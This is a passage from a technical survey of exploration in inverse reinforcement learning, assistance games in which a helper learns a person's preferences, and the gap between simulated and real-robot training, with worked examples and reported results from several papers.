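$$|r_h(s,a) - \hat r_h(s,a)| \le A_h(s,a)\,\big|\pi^E_h(a \mid s) - \hat\pi^E_h(a \mid s)\big| + \sum_{s'} V_{h+1}(s')\,\big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big|.$$

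The first term comes from misjudging what the expert would do, and the second from misjudging where an action leads. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state at a given step, one recommendation from the expert there removes the first term. The second shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries, so learning the dynamics takes most of the work. If the expert's actions vary, the agent also has to discover every action the expert ever takes, which can be slow if some are rare.

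Suppose the treasure is really worth 8 and $q$ is 0.1, but the agent estimates $q$ as 0.15. It will conclude that the treasure is worth at most 6, and so will exclude the true reward function. The bound guarantees that its set still contains a reward function close to the true one. Here, that is one in which the treasure is worth 8 and walking the path gives a reward of $-8 \times 0.05 = -0.4$.

As in ordinary RL, errors matter less in states that are hard to reach, so the agent doesn't need to learn every reward equally well.

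### AceIRL

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, AceIRL, determines where such an agent should explore. The agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps and observes what the expert would do in each state it visits, but it receives no rewards.

AceIRL first calculates how far off each inferred reward could be:

$$C^h(s,a) = (H-h)\,R_{\max}\,\min\!\left(1,\ 2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell}{n}}\right), \qquad \ell = \log\frac{24\,SAH\,n^2}{\delta}.$$

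Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. These intervals are conservative. With 40 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\delta = 0.1$, the agent has to try an action 193 times before its interval becomes narrower than the maximum width.

The algorithm then adds up the uncertainty that lies ahead:

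$$E^h(s,a) = C^h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} E^{h+1}(s',a'),$$

with a cap at $(H-h)R_{\max}$. This is a Bellman equation with uncertainty in place of reward. An ordinary planner can solve it, and the solution will lead the agent through well-known states to reach a poorly known one. The agent explores for a batch of episodes, updates its estimates and plans again. It stops when four times the largest $E$ at the starting state is at most the target error $\varepsilon$.

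A simple version of AceIRL, called Greedy, follows this plan directly. The full version looks for the exploration policy that should leave the least uncertainty after the next batch. It also ignores uncertainty about clearly bad policies by picking a reward function that fits the data so far and considering only policies that are close to optimal under it.

When AceIRL stops, every reward function in the true feasible set should have a counterpart in the estimated set that leads to a nearly equally good policy, and vice versa. The guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$, after a number of samples of order

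$$\frac{H^5 R_{\max}^2\, SA}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The full version can need fewer if the expert's actions are much better than the alternatives.

Lindner and colleagues prove the same bound for an agent that has a generative model and uses it to sample every state and action equally often. Having to reach each state by acting therefore raises the number of samples guaranteed to be enough in the worst case by at most a constant or logarithmic factor. But both results are upper bounds, so the two agents can still need very different amounts of data on a particular problem, as they did in Lindner and colleagues' simulations. The table gives the number of samples needed to bring normalised regret below 0.4, where 0 is the best policy and 1 the worst.

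| Environment | Generative model, uniform sampling | AceIRL | AceIRL Greedy | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 10,780 | 24,180 | 17,840 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 11,580 | 16,240 | 23,640 |
| Chain | 78 | 142 | 153 | 161 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 48 | 46 | 45 |

On Four Paths, a version of the crossroads, AceIRL needed nearly six times as many samples as the agent with a generative model. AceIRL did better than random exploration, but Greedy did worse. AceIRL's advantage also depends on frequent replanning. With 200 episodes per batch instead of 50, it needed 16,160 samples on Four Paths, almost as many as random exploration. In Gridworld, the choice of method made almost no difference.

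Zhao and colleagues found that the guarantee's error measure can be zero even when the true and estimated reward sets differ substantially. They also corrected the bound by replacing $S$ with $S^2$, because the estimates must be accurate for every reward function in the set at once. The same correction presumably applies to the agent with a generative model, which uses the same confidence intervals, so the comparison between the two agents would still stand.

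### Exploring before there is a reward

AceIRL borrows from reward-free exploration, in which an agent explores before it receives a reward function and must collect enough data to plan well for whichever one it gets later. Any area could turn out to matter, so the agent tries to cover everything that some policy could reach instead of concentrating on promising areas.

Zhao and colleagues use this to turn inverse RL with exploration into a problem of learning from recorded data. Their algorithm first runs a reward-free method to find a policy that covers the environment well. It follows this policy for many episodes and records where each action leads and what the expert would do. From these records it estimates the dynamics and the expert policy, puts both into the formula for feasible rewards, and subtracts a penalty that is larger where there is less data. The penalty keeps each estimated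 reward from exceeding the true one, so an agent that later plans with these estimates does not favor states that look good only because of an estimation error.

The algorithm needs about $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to recover the whole feasible set, compared with about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ for ordinary RL with known rewards. The extra factor of $S$ arises because an agent that must handle every possible $V$ effectively has to learn the full transition table, not just the average value of the next state. Zhao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor when there are at least as many actions as states. If the designer can narrow the candidates to a small family of reward functions, most of the extra episodes become unnecessary.

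Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse RL is not much harder than ordinary RL, but their guarantee for exploring agents applies only when the error $\varepsilon$ is at most $H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, that is about $10^{-17}$, and reaching it would take around $10^{40}$ episodes. The result describes how the number of episodes grows for extremely small errors, and gives little idea of how many a real agent would need.

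These methods also don't count reward lost while exploring. In the example with 40 states, AceIRL would have to set out on the treasure path 193 times before its interval for that choice narrowed at all, even though the expert recommended the carrot every time. If the treasure is worth nothing to the expert, those attempts lose about 174 units of reward. That loss is acceptable in a sandbox but may not be in live use.

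### Scoring an apprentice against the expert

Regret normally compares an agent with the best policy, but without a reward function nobody can say which policy is best. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, compare the agent with the expert instead. They work with costs between 0 and 1, so lower totals are better. Over $K$ episodes, the regret is

$$\max_{c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^{\pi_k}_c - V^{\pi^E}_c\big],$$

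where $V^{\pi}_c$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under cost function $c$, and $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent used in episode $k$. The maximum picks the cost function that makes the agent's whole run look worst. If even this figure is small, the agent has lost little under the expert's real cost function, whatever it is. Every episode counts, including the early ones.

Their algorithm updates a cost function and a policy after each episode. It raises the cost of whatever the agent does more often than the expert and lowers the cost of whatever it does less often. If the agent steps in a puddle in 30% of episodes and the expert in 5%, the cost of stepping in the puddle goes up. The algorithm then shifts the policy slightly towards lower costs, and it counts actions whose results are still uncertain as lower in cost than estimated. This optimism makes the agent explore.

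An agent that imitates an expert from only a few demonstrations has reason to explore, because it will sooner or later reach a state that none of them covers. It then needs to know the dynamics to get back to states the demonstrations cover. With unlimited demonstrations it wouldn't need to explore, since it could look up what the expert does in every state the expert visits. Behaviour cloning, which only learns to predict the expert's action in each state, has no mechanism for getting back, and small errors can accumulate over an episode. In simulations with a small state space, Shani and colleagues found that regret was consistently lower with the exploration bonus than without it, however many demonstrations the agent had.

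Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that with $N$ demonstrations the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{H^4S^2A\,K} + K\sqrt{\frac{H^3SA}{N}}.$$

The average of the first term shrinks as the agent gains experience. The second term grows in proportion to $K$, because more practice doesn't show the agent exactly what the expert does. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, it takes about 20,000 demonstrations to reduce the second term to 1 per episode, out of a possible 10. Far fewer can be enough in practice. A neural-network version of the algorithm learned to imitate experts on simulated control tasks from 10 demonstrations per task.

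### Seeing where the expert goes but not how

A robot that learns from videos may see what happens but not which commands would produce it. In *MobILE*, Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021) study an agent that sees only the states an expert passes through. Such an agent must experiment even with unlimited recordings.

Suppose an agent faces a row of buttons, one of which turns on a green light more often than the others. Its recordings of an expert show how often the light comes on, but not which button the expert presses. The agent therefore has a bandit problem in which it knows how good the best button is but not which one it is. Kidambi and colleagues use this construction to prove that, with $A$ actions, any algorithm can have regret of at least order $\sqrt{AT}$ over $T$ episodes. Going from 10 actions to 1,000 multiplies this lower bound by ten. If the agent can see the expert's actions,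 the standard bound on the error of behaviour cloning grows only with $\sqrt{\log A}$, so the same change increases it by about 73%.

Their algorithm, MobILE, learns a model of the dynamics and looks for a policy that visits the same states as the expert. It subtracts a bonus from the penalty for differing from the expert wherever the model is uncertain. The agent is thus free to explore in unfamiliar places and has to imitate closely in familiar ones. Kidambi and colleagues state their main theorem for the best policy found in $T$ episodes, but the proof bounds the total shortfall over all of them. For a small state space the average shortfall is at most of order

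$$\frac{H^3S\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{T}} + H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal F|}{N}},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of cost functions under consideration and $N$ is the number of expert samples. As in online apprenticeship learning, more practice reduces only the first term.

On five simulated control tasks, MobILE matched or outperformed two methods that were given the expert's actions. Without its exploration bonus, it learned more slowly or failed to match the expert.

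### Exploration inside inverse RL

Algorithms meant only to imitate an expert can also require a lot of exploration, which is easy to overlook. Many inverse RL methods have two loops. The outer loop finds a reward function under which the expert scores higher than the agent's policies so far. The inner loop uses ordinary RL to find a good policy for that reward function. If the dynamics are unknown, the inner loop has to explore, often without guidance from the demonstrations.

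*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) and *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrate this with a tree of choices. Suppose each episode consists of 20 left or right turns, and the expert always turns left. The outer loop proposes a reward of 1 for reaching the expert's endpoint and, mistakenly, for reaching one other of the roughly one million endpoints. An agent that ignores the demonstrations and tries endpoints in random order will need about 350,000 episodes on average to find a rewarded one. In the next round, the outer loop may move the mistaken reward to a different endpoint.

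Earlier work avoided the search by starting the agent from states along the expert's path. This requires a simulator or an environment that someone can reset freely. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning a backflip, where nobody can place the robot in mid-air halfway through the movement.

Ren and colleagues observe that the inner loop is solving a harder problem than necessary. The agent doesn't need the best policy for each proposed reward function. It only has to do as well as the expert, on average over the proposals. If $J(\pi, r)$ is the expected total of reward function $r$ under policy $\pi$, then after $T$ rounds

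$$J(\pi^E, r) - J(\bar\pi, r) \le \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_\pi(T)}{T} + H\,\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_f(T)}{T}.$$

Here $r$ is the true reward function and $\bar\pi$ is a policy chosen at random from the agent's policies. $\mathrm{Reg}_\pi$ is the total shortfall of the agent's policies against the expert on the proposed rewards, and $\mathrm{Reg}_f$ measures how far those rewards fell short of the one that would best have separated the agent from the expert. The proof assumes that the outer loop could have proposed the true reward function.

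One way to compete with the expert is to train the inner loop on a mixture of the agent's own experience and the expert's demonstrations, which contain examples of good outcomes from the start. Ren and colleagues' second method also fits a model of the dynamics to this mixture and trains the agent inside the model, where it can restart from any of the expert's states. In a large simulated maze with a four-legged robot, earlier interactive methods earned no reward. Training on the mixture alone earned some, but less than behaviour cloning. Adding practice in the learned model earned more than behaviour cloning, without any resets to expert states in the maze itself.

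Wu and colleagues explain that adding demonstrations may not be enough, because an ordinary RL algorithm can still overestimate paths it has never taken and has to try them to find out that they are bad. They address this with pessimism, assigning low values to actions that the data don't cover. In the tree, the agent has no data on right turns, so it assumes they are bad and always goes left.

In a smaller maze, the agent with pessimism reached 97% of the expert's performance. Behaviour cloning reached 74%, and the same kind of agent with demonstrations but no pessimism reached 21%. The benefit of pessimism depends on the task. When a simulated running robot had a 1% chance of making a random movement at each step, the agent without pessimism still matched the expert.

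Agents need optimism in the river or a bandit, but pessimism works here because the demonstrations already show where a good outcome is. Wu and colleagues caution that pessimism may be the wrong approach if the agent can't do what the expert does and has to reach the goal by another route. The methods in both 2024 papers reduce interaction, which would probably also reduce losses in live use. But the papers evaluate the trained policies and, unlike the apprenticeship results, don't add up the reward lost during training.

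Staying close to the expert also limits what an agent can learn about the reward function. At the crossroads, an imitator takes the carrot path, does as well as the expert, and never finds out how hard the treasure path is. If someone later builds an easy road to the treasure, the imitator can't tell whether the expert didn't want the treasure or just couldn't reach it. An agent that had explored would know that the old path rarely led to the treasure, so the expert's advice about it is a poor guide to the new road.

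## Serving a person while still learning what they want

The expert at the crossroads recommends the carrot path whatever the agent does. But when a helper works alongside someone, its actions affect what the person does and therefore what it can learn. If it always serves dinner at seven, it won't find out when the person would have chosen to eat. It also never sees the reward, which is the person's satisfaction, even though every bad guess lowers it.

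### Tea or coffee

A helper brings someone a hot drink every morning and is 70% sure that they want tea rather than coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The person drinks either one without comment, so serving tea has an expected value of 0.7 a day and reveals nothing about their preference. The helper can instead offer a choice. The interruption makes that day worth only 0.5, but the answer shows the helper which drink they prefer, so every later day is worth 1.

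If there is only one day, guessing wins by 0.7 to 0.5. Over two days, offering the choice first wins by 1.5 to 1.4. For a helper that is sure with probability $p$ and has $n$ days, offering the choice is better when

$$0.5 + (n-1) > pn, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > \frac{0.5}{1-p}.$$

A helper that is 90% sure should offer the choice if it will serve for at least six days, and one that is 99% sure should offer it if it will serve for at least 51 days.

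The conflict arises here because the helper can't see the reward. If the helper could see whether the person enjoyed the tea, serving it would also reveal what the person wants, and following the best guess for two days would earn 1.7.

### Learning from corrections

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that carries out a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has a known reward $R$, such as one for parking in a tight space. The person also has concerns that stay the same across tasks and are hard to write down, such as not boxing in other cars. These form a second reward function, $\theta_\star$, which gives each state a number between −1 and 1. The person always acts optimally for the sum $\theta_\star + R$, and the agent has to infer $\theta_\star$. Adding the same constant to every state's reward never changes the best policy,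 so the agent can set $\theta_\star$ to 0 at one reference state.

If the agent may pick the tasks, it can use binary search to estimate how much each state is worth to the person. It picks an environment in which, from every state except the reference state, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state and stay there. Staying is better if $\theta_\star(s) + R(s)$ is positive, and the agent controls $R(s)$. Suppose a state is worth 0.3 to the person. With $R(s) = 0$ the person stays, so the value is at least 0. With $R(s) = -0.5$ the person leaves, so it is at most 0.5. With $R(s) = -0.25$ the person stays, so it is between 0.25 and 0.5.

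Each task halves the interval, so the number of tasks grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. Seven tasks are enough for an error below 0.01. The number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration covers all of them and the agent can run all the searches at once.

These tasks serve only to find out what the person wants, so they don't help someone who wants a car parked. Amin and colleagues therefore also let nature pick the tasks, in the worst possible order. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person checks it. A policy that falls short of the best one by more than $\varepsilon$ counts as a mistake, and the person then demonstrates the best policy.

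The agent keeps track of an ellipsoid that contains $\theta_\star$ and acts as if the centre, $c$, were the truth. Let $x$ be the discounted share of time that the agent's policy spends in each state, and $x^\star$ the same for the person's. After a mistake, the agent knows that the person's policy is better by more than $\varepsilon$ under $\theta_\star + R$ but no better under $c + R$. Subtracting one inequality from the other gives

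$$(\theta_\star - c)^\top (x^\star - x) > \varepsilon,$$

so $\theta_\star$ lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains. With $d$ unknown numbers, this multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, a reduction of at least 4% for $d = 10$. The cuts never remove points within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\theta_\star$, so the shrinking has to stop, and the agent makes at most

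$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes, which is of order $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$. For ten unknown numbers and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this allows 1,065 mistakes, while binary search would need four tasks. A better algorithm could close only part of this gap. Nature can ask about one unknown number at a time, in such a way that any agent is wrong about half the time, and this forces on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes.

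The agent doesn't need to explore here, because the person corrects it whenever its guess is bad enough. The tea helper would be in the same position if the person poured away the wrong drink and made the right one. But the person has to check every task. The bound also leaves out how bad each mistake is and any loss smaller than $\varepsilon$.

The agent may never identify $\theta_\star$. For example, if the same task keeps recurring, the agent only needs to copy the first demonstration each time.

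People usually show a single run rather than a full policy. In this case, Amin and colleagues have the person take over from the state where the agent went wrong, since a fresh run from the start might never reach that state. A single run is noisy, so the agent combines several corrections before each cut. The bound on mistakes then grows roughly as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

### Unlocking doors

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a helper that gets no corrections and has to learn from how the person responds to its help. In the main example, a person walks through a maze towards a target, and a helper that doesn't know the target unlocks doors. At the start of each episode, the helper commits to a policy, which the person sees before responding. The helper is in effect choosing the person's maze, and its choice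 affects how much it can learn. If it opens only the left door at a junction, seeing the person turn left tells it very little about the target.

Their main theorem assumes that the person responds optimally and that the helper's policies can create any dynamics for the person. Under these assumptions, there is a helper policy and a single optimal response to it that together identify the person's reward function up to scale and an added constant, neither of which affects which policy is best.

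For example, suppose a helper knows that coffee is worth 1 to a person and water 0, but not that tea is worth 0.6. It builds two identical rooms. In each, the person can take tea or go through a door that has a 60% chance of leading to coffee and otherwise leads to water. The person is indifferent, so they might take the tea in one room and the door in the other. Both choices are optimal only if tea is worth exactly 0.6, so the helper would learn its value. With a 50% chance of coffee, the person would take the tea in both rooms, and the helper would learn only that tea is worth at least 0.5.

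The helper would already have to know what the person wants to build the ideal rooms. Under the theorem, it can therefore check a guess in a single episode, but it still has to come up with the guess.

Kleine Büning and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding a good policy. After each episode, the helper works out the feasible reward set for all the person's responses so far. It picks a reward function from this set at random, plans the best joint behaviour for it, and commits to its own part of the plan. The average regret falls to zero with probability 1, under these assumptions:

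- the helper knows the dynamics and sees the person's full policy after each episode;
- the person responds optimally and breaks ties at random;
- if a wrong reward function leads to a bad plan, the person has some optimal response to that plan that would rule the function out.

They don't prove how fast the regret falls. They expect that a bound would depend on how much the helper can affect the dynamics.

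The tea example violates the last assumption. The person drinks whatever arrives, so their response never rules out either preference, and the helper would keep picking a drink at random. It would never offer a choice, because that isn't the best plan for either a tea drinker or a coffee drinker. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason in the example with 100 doors and a guide.

The algorithm does well when the person's responses are informative. In one experiment, the helper and a simulated person moved a cart around a 7×7 grid. The person knew the locations of three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, and the helper could unlock two doors at a time. After a few episodes, the helper's regret per episode was well below that of a learner that saw only the person's response to the first, randomly chosen policy.

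A second experiment dropped the assumption that the person responds optimally. The simulated person chose each action with probability proportional to $e^{10Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value, so between two actions whose values differed by 0.1, they chose the better one about 73% of the time. The helper also saw only the steps taken in each episode, ten on average. Watching more episodes in the same maze improved its estimate of the rewards, but watching episodes in new mazes improved it much more.

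### Which maze teaches most

A helper that cared only about information would instead choose the maze that should reveal most about whatever is still uncertain. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known list of possible dynamics and lets the learner choose in this way which one the expert demonstrates in next. To make the choice, the method estimates how much the expert's behaviour in each maze would change if the reward function were slightly different.

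These estimates are reliable only once the learner has a rough idea of the rewards, so the method first goes through the mazes in turn. After that, the learned reward function's worst shortfall on any maze in the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, and this rate doesn't depend on how many mazes there are. In tests with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through them in turn did with 100.

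The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is worth more than another. That is useful in a laboratory, but a person in live use would lose everything they wanted from that episode. Villin and colleagues count the demonstrations but not what the expert loses in them. A live helper would have to count that loss, just as the tea helper counts the 0.2 it gives up by offering a choice.

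### When the helper doesn't know the dynamics

All three papers assume that the learner knows the dynamics. The exploration methods of Lindner and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues drop this assumption, but in both, the expert's policy stays the same whatever the agent does.

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (2023) studies a setting closer to live help. A robot acts first, and a human who knows the world perfectly responds as well as possible. The robot has to learn both how the world works and how the human behaves, and it is judged on the regret it accumulates while learning. An expert partner can make learning harder by preventing the failures the robot would learn from. If the partner always steers a shared load around obstacles, for example, the robot may never find out that its route was bad.

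*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows the two sides to have different goals, as a car and a pedestrian do at a crossing. The learner observes its own reward and infers the other side's. In a simulated navigation task with a robot and a human, the robot scored −21.1 with this method, compared with −20.2 when both sides had their reward functions from the start and −54.2 with a method that assumed a shared goal.

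Mao and colleagues don't list known dynamics among their assumptions, but their algorithm repeatedly recomputes both sides' policies by reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of practice. Their theorem shows that the algorithm converges, but doesn't bound the reward lost before then. None of these papers bounds the regret of a helper that never sees a reward and has to learn an MDP's dynamics while working alongside a person who reacts to what the helper does.

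### A person who teaches

People who know a helper is watching may change their behavior to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, rather than to get coffee for itself.

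Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the current state and the robot's belief about the reward function are all the person and the robot need to act optimally. Finding their best joint behaviour therefore means planning over beliefs. The tea example is a very small case, in which the belief is a single number, 70%.

In a second example, a human makes two office supplies, and then a robot sees which ones and makes many more. Paperclips are worth $\theta$ each and staples $1-\theta$, and at first the robot considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

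Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. A human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In general, the total is $92(1-\theta)$ if the human makes two staples and 51 if the human makes one of each, so a human who prefers staples should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is above $41/92$, or about 0.446.

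Acting optimally is not always the best way for a person to teach a robot what they want, even if the robot expects exactly that behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while a teaching demonstration might visit two good places. Robots that watched teaching demonstrations had significantly lower regret afterwards than those that watched expert ones. With teaching demonstrations, regret was lowest when the robot assumed that the human was good but imperfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that produce the same best path.

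The best joint behaviour assumes that the two sides agree in advance on what each action means, which a real person and a robot can't easily do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how the two sides could work out a shared code as they go. In each round the human has a preference, which may differ from the previous round's, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the resulting reward. Nothing else carries over between rounds.

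Their algorithms are the first efficient ones with a proven guarantee for this repeated game. Over $T$ rounds, the pair earns at least 63% (exactly, $1 - 1/e$) of what the best fixed code would have earned, minus an amount of order $T^{3/4}$. If the two sides share a simple convention from the start, that amount falls to order $\sqrt T$. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger percentage unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. So finding a shared code is hard in the worst case, even when the assistant sees every reward.

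Most early work on such games involved about ten possible goals or fewer. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed for exact planning by using the fact that the human has full information. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a Minecraft game in which an assistant helps a person build a house without knowing which of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans the person has in mind.

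A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing in this game. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and reduced its reward, so it stopped placing them. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant instead uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, then plans with those predictions. With a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It also reduced the number of actions that real players needed. When it built walls too high and a player broke one block, it removed the others at that height.

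### A person who is still finding out

The people described so far know what they want, but *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) considers a person who is still learning this. In each round the person asks for an option, and the robot provides that option or a different one. The person then sees the reward, but the robot sees only the person's requests.

If the person knows the best option and only makes random slips, the robot can provide whatever they have asked for most often. Suppose one of two drinks is worth 0.2 more than the other, and the person asks for it 70% of the time. The robot's total expected loss is then at most 2.4, however many days it serves. This is easier than an ordinary bandit problem, in which the total expected loss, or regret, keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

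The same robot can fail badly with a person who is still learning. Suppose tea is worth 0.6 to someone, and coffee, which they have never tried, would be worth 1 on 80% of mornings and 0 on the rest. If they choose greedily and their first coffee is a bad one, they will ask for tea from then on. The robot counts the requests, concludes that they prefer tea, and never brings coffee, so they lose 0.2 a day on average. Observing more requests would average out random mistakes, but it doesn't correct this underestimate because the person never tries coffee again.

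The robot can prevent this by exploring on the person's behalf. If it occasionally brings coffee unasked, the person's average for coffee will rise towards 0.8 and they will start asking for it. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret goes to zero if the robot keeps trying every option forever, but less and less often, and otherwise provides the most requested one. The person's most frequent request only has to be the option with the best average so far.

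They also trained robots to help simulated people in a 50-round bandit with four options that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much a robot changed the total reward when it had the right model of the person, and when it assumed that the person knew the best option and made only random mistakes.

| How the person chooses | Change with the right model | Change when assuming random slips |
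|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Noisy relative of UCB | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Knows the best option, with random slips | +1.46 | +1.46 |

A robot that assumed the person's mistakes were random slips was worse than no robot for four of the five kinds of learner. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. A robot trained to help a Thompson sampler left the epsilon-greedy person 2.18 worse off. The Gittins index was hard to improve on because it is already close to the best possible strategy.

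A person who repeats a choice after it succeeds and switches after it fails does poorly alone, because they leave even the best option every time it fails. But the robot can work out exactly what the last reward was from their next request, so it can run a good bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself. With help, this person's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy. So how well someone chooses alone doesn't determine how easy they are to help.

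All of these people were simulated, and their environment had no states. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that simulated people who act by planning or reinforcement learning can differ a lot from real ones. The harm from a wrong model of the person can be limited, though. Villin and colleagues prove that their guarantees still hold for an imperfect expert, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour. This error is small if the person is nearly optimal, but the tea drinker who has given up on coffee falls short by the same amount every day.

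A helper can also pay people to try things. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies a payer that sees only the choices of someone still learning their own rewards. In one example, a health service pays patients to take their medicine and sees whether they do, but not how much they benefit. If a patient skips the medicine when unpaid but takes it for £2, skipping it seems to be worth up to £2 more to them than taking it. The paper proves that the payer can estimate the rewards accurately and make its average regret go to zero if the person makes wrong choices rarely enough. An epsilon-greedy learner meets this condition.

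## How far learning can be moved out of live use

Mistakes in live use have real consequences, so designers usually want an agent to learn as much as possible elsewhere. The agent can practise in a simulator, learn from records of what others have done, or use a fixed policy for a while and learn only between deployments.

### Practising in a simulator

No simulator matches the world exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many reasons. Simulators usually treat robot parts as perfectly rigid and use simplified rules for friction and contact. They rarely model how a battery's voltage drops under load and with age, and they represent people as simple agents that follow preset movements. The difference between a policy's scores in simulation and in reality is called the performance gap.

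Small errors can add up to a large gap. Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulated probability of any outcome is within $\varepsilon$ of the real one. In a task of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy in the simulator then falls short of the best real policy by at most

$$2H^2\varepsilon.$$

Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* that a classic result, the simulation lemma, limits how much reward a policy chosen in simulation can lose in reality, compared with the best policy, to $2H^2\varepsilon$. At each of the $H$ steps, reality can depart from the simulation with probability up to $\varepsilon$, and each departure can change the total reward by up to $H$. The bound includes a factor of 2 because errors can make the chosen policy look better than it is and the best one look worse. With 20 steps and errors of 1%,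 the bound is 8 out of a possible 20.

Many policies transfer better than that. But training favours behaviour that scores well in the simulator, which can include behaviour that works only because of the simulator's errors. Yu, Huey and colleagues measured this effect on eight robot-hand tasks in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026). They started with policies that imitated human demonstrations on the real robot, then trained them further in simulation by several methods.

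| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| After unconstrained training | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| After learning small corrections to each action | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| After training with SCORE | 76.2% | 89.9% |

Unconstrained training made the policies much better in simulation but worse in reality. In one task, the hand learned to strike the table and trap a ball in a way that worked only under the simulator's contact rules.

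SCORE, Yu and colleagues' method, leaves the starting policy unchanged. That policy turns random numbers into actions, and SCORE learns which numbers to give it and how to slightly correct the resulting actions. This keeps the hand close to movements the starting policy could produce. SCORE did better on the real robot than in simulation, probably because the simulation varied the objects' positions and physical properties more widely. Each task had only 8 to 24 real trials, but the differences between the methods are large.

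*SO-101 Bench* (2026) reports that every robot policy it tested succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. It concludes that comparisons between policies in simulation still hold in reality. The table above suggests that they may not hold if the policies were trained in the simulator used to compare them.

Designers often reduce the gap between simulation and reality by varying friction, mass and other properties across many simulated copies of the robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) compared policies for a four-legged robot trained with 128 and with 8,192 such copies. They did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the policy trained with 128 copies was less stable and earned much less reward.

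A simulator that is too inaccurate to teach a task may still teach an agent how to explore. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. The policy that solved the task in simulation failed in all six real trials. They then trained a varied set of policies in simulation, used these to collect data on the real robot, and learned the task from that data. This worked in all six trials. The varied policies only had to hit the puck in different ways, which doesn't take the precision needed to reach a target but still produces data on how the puck moves.

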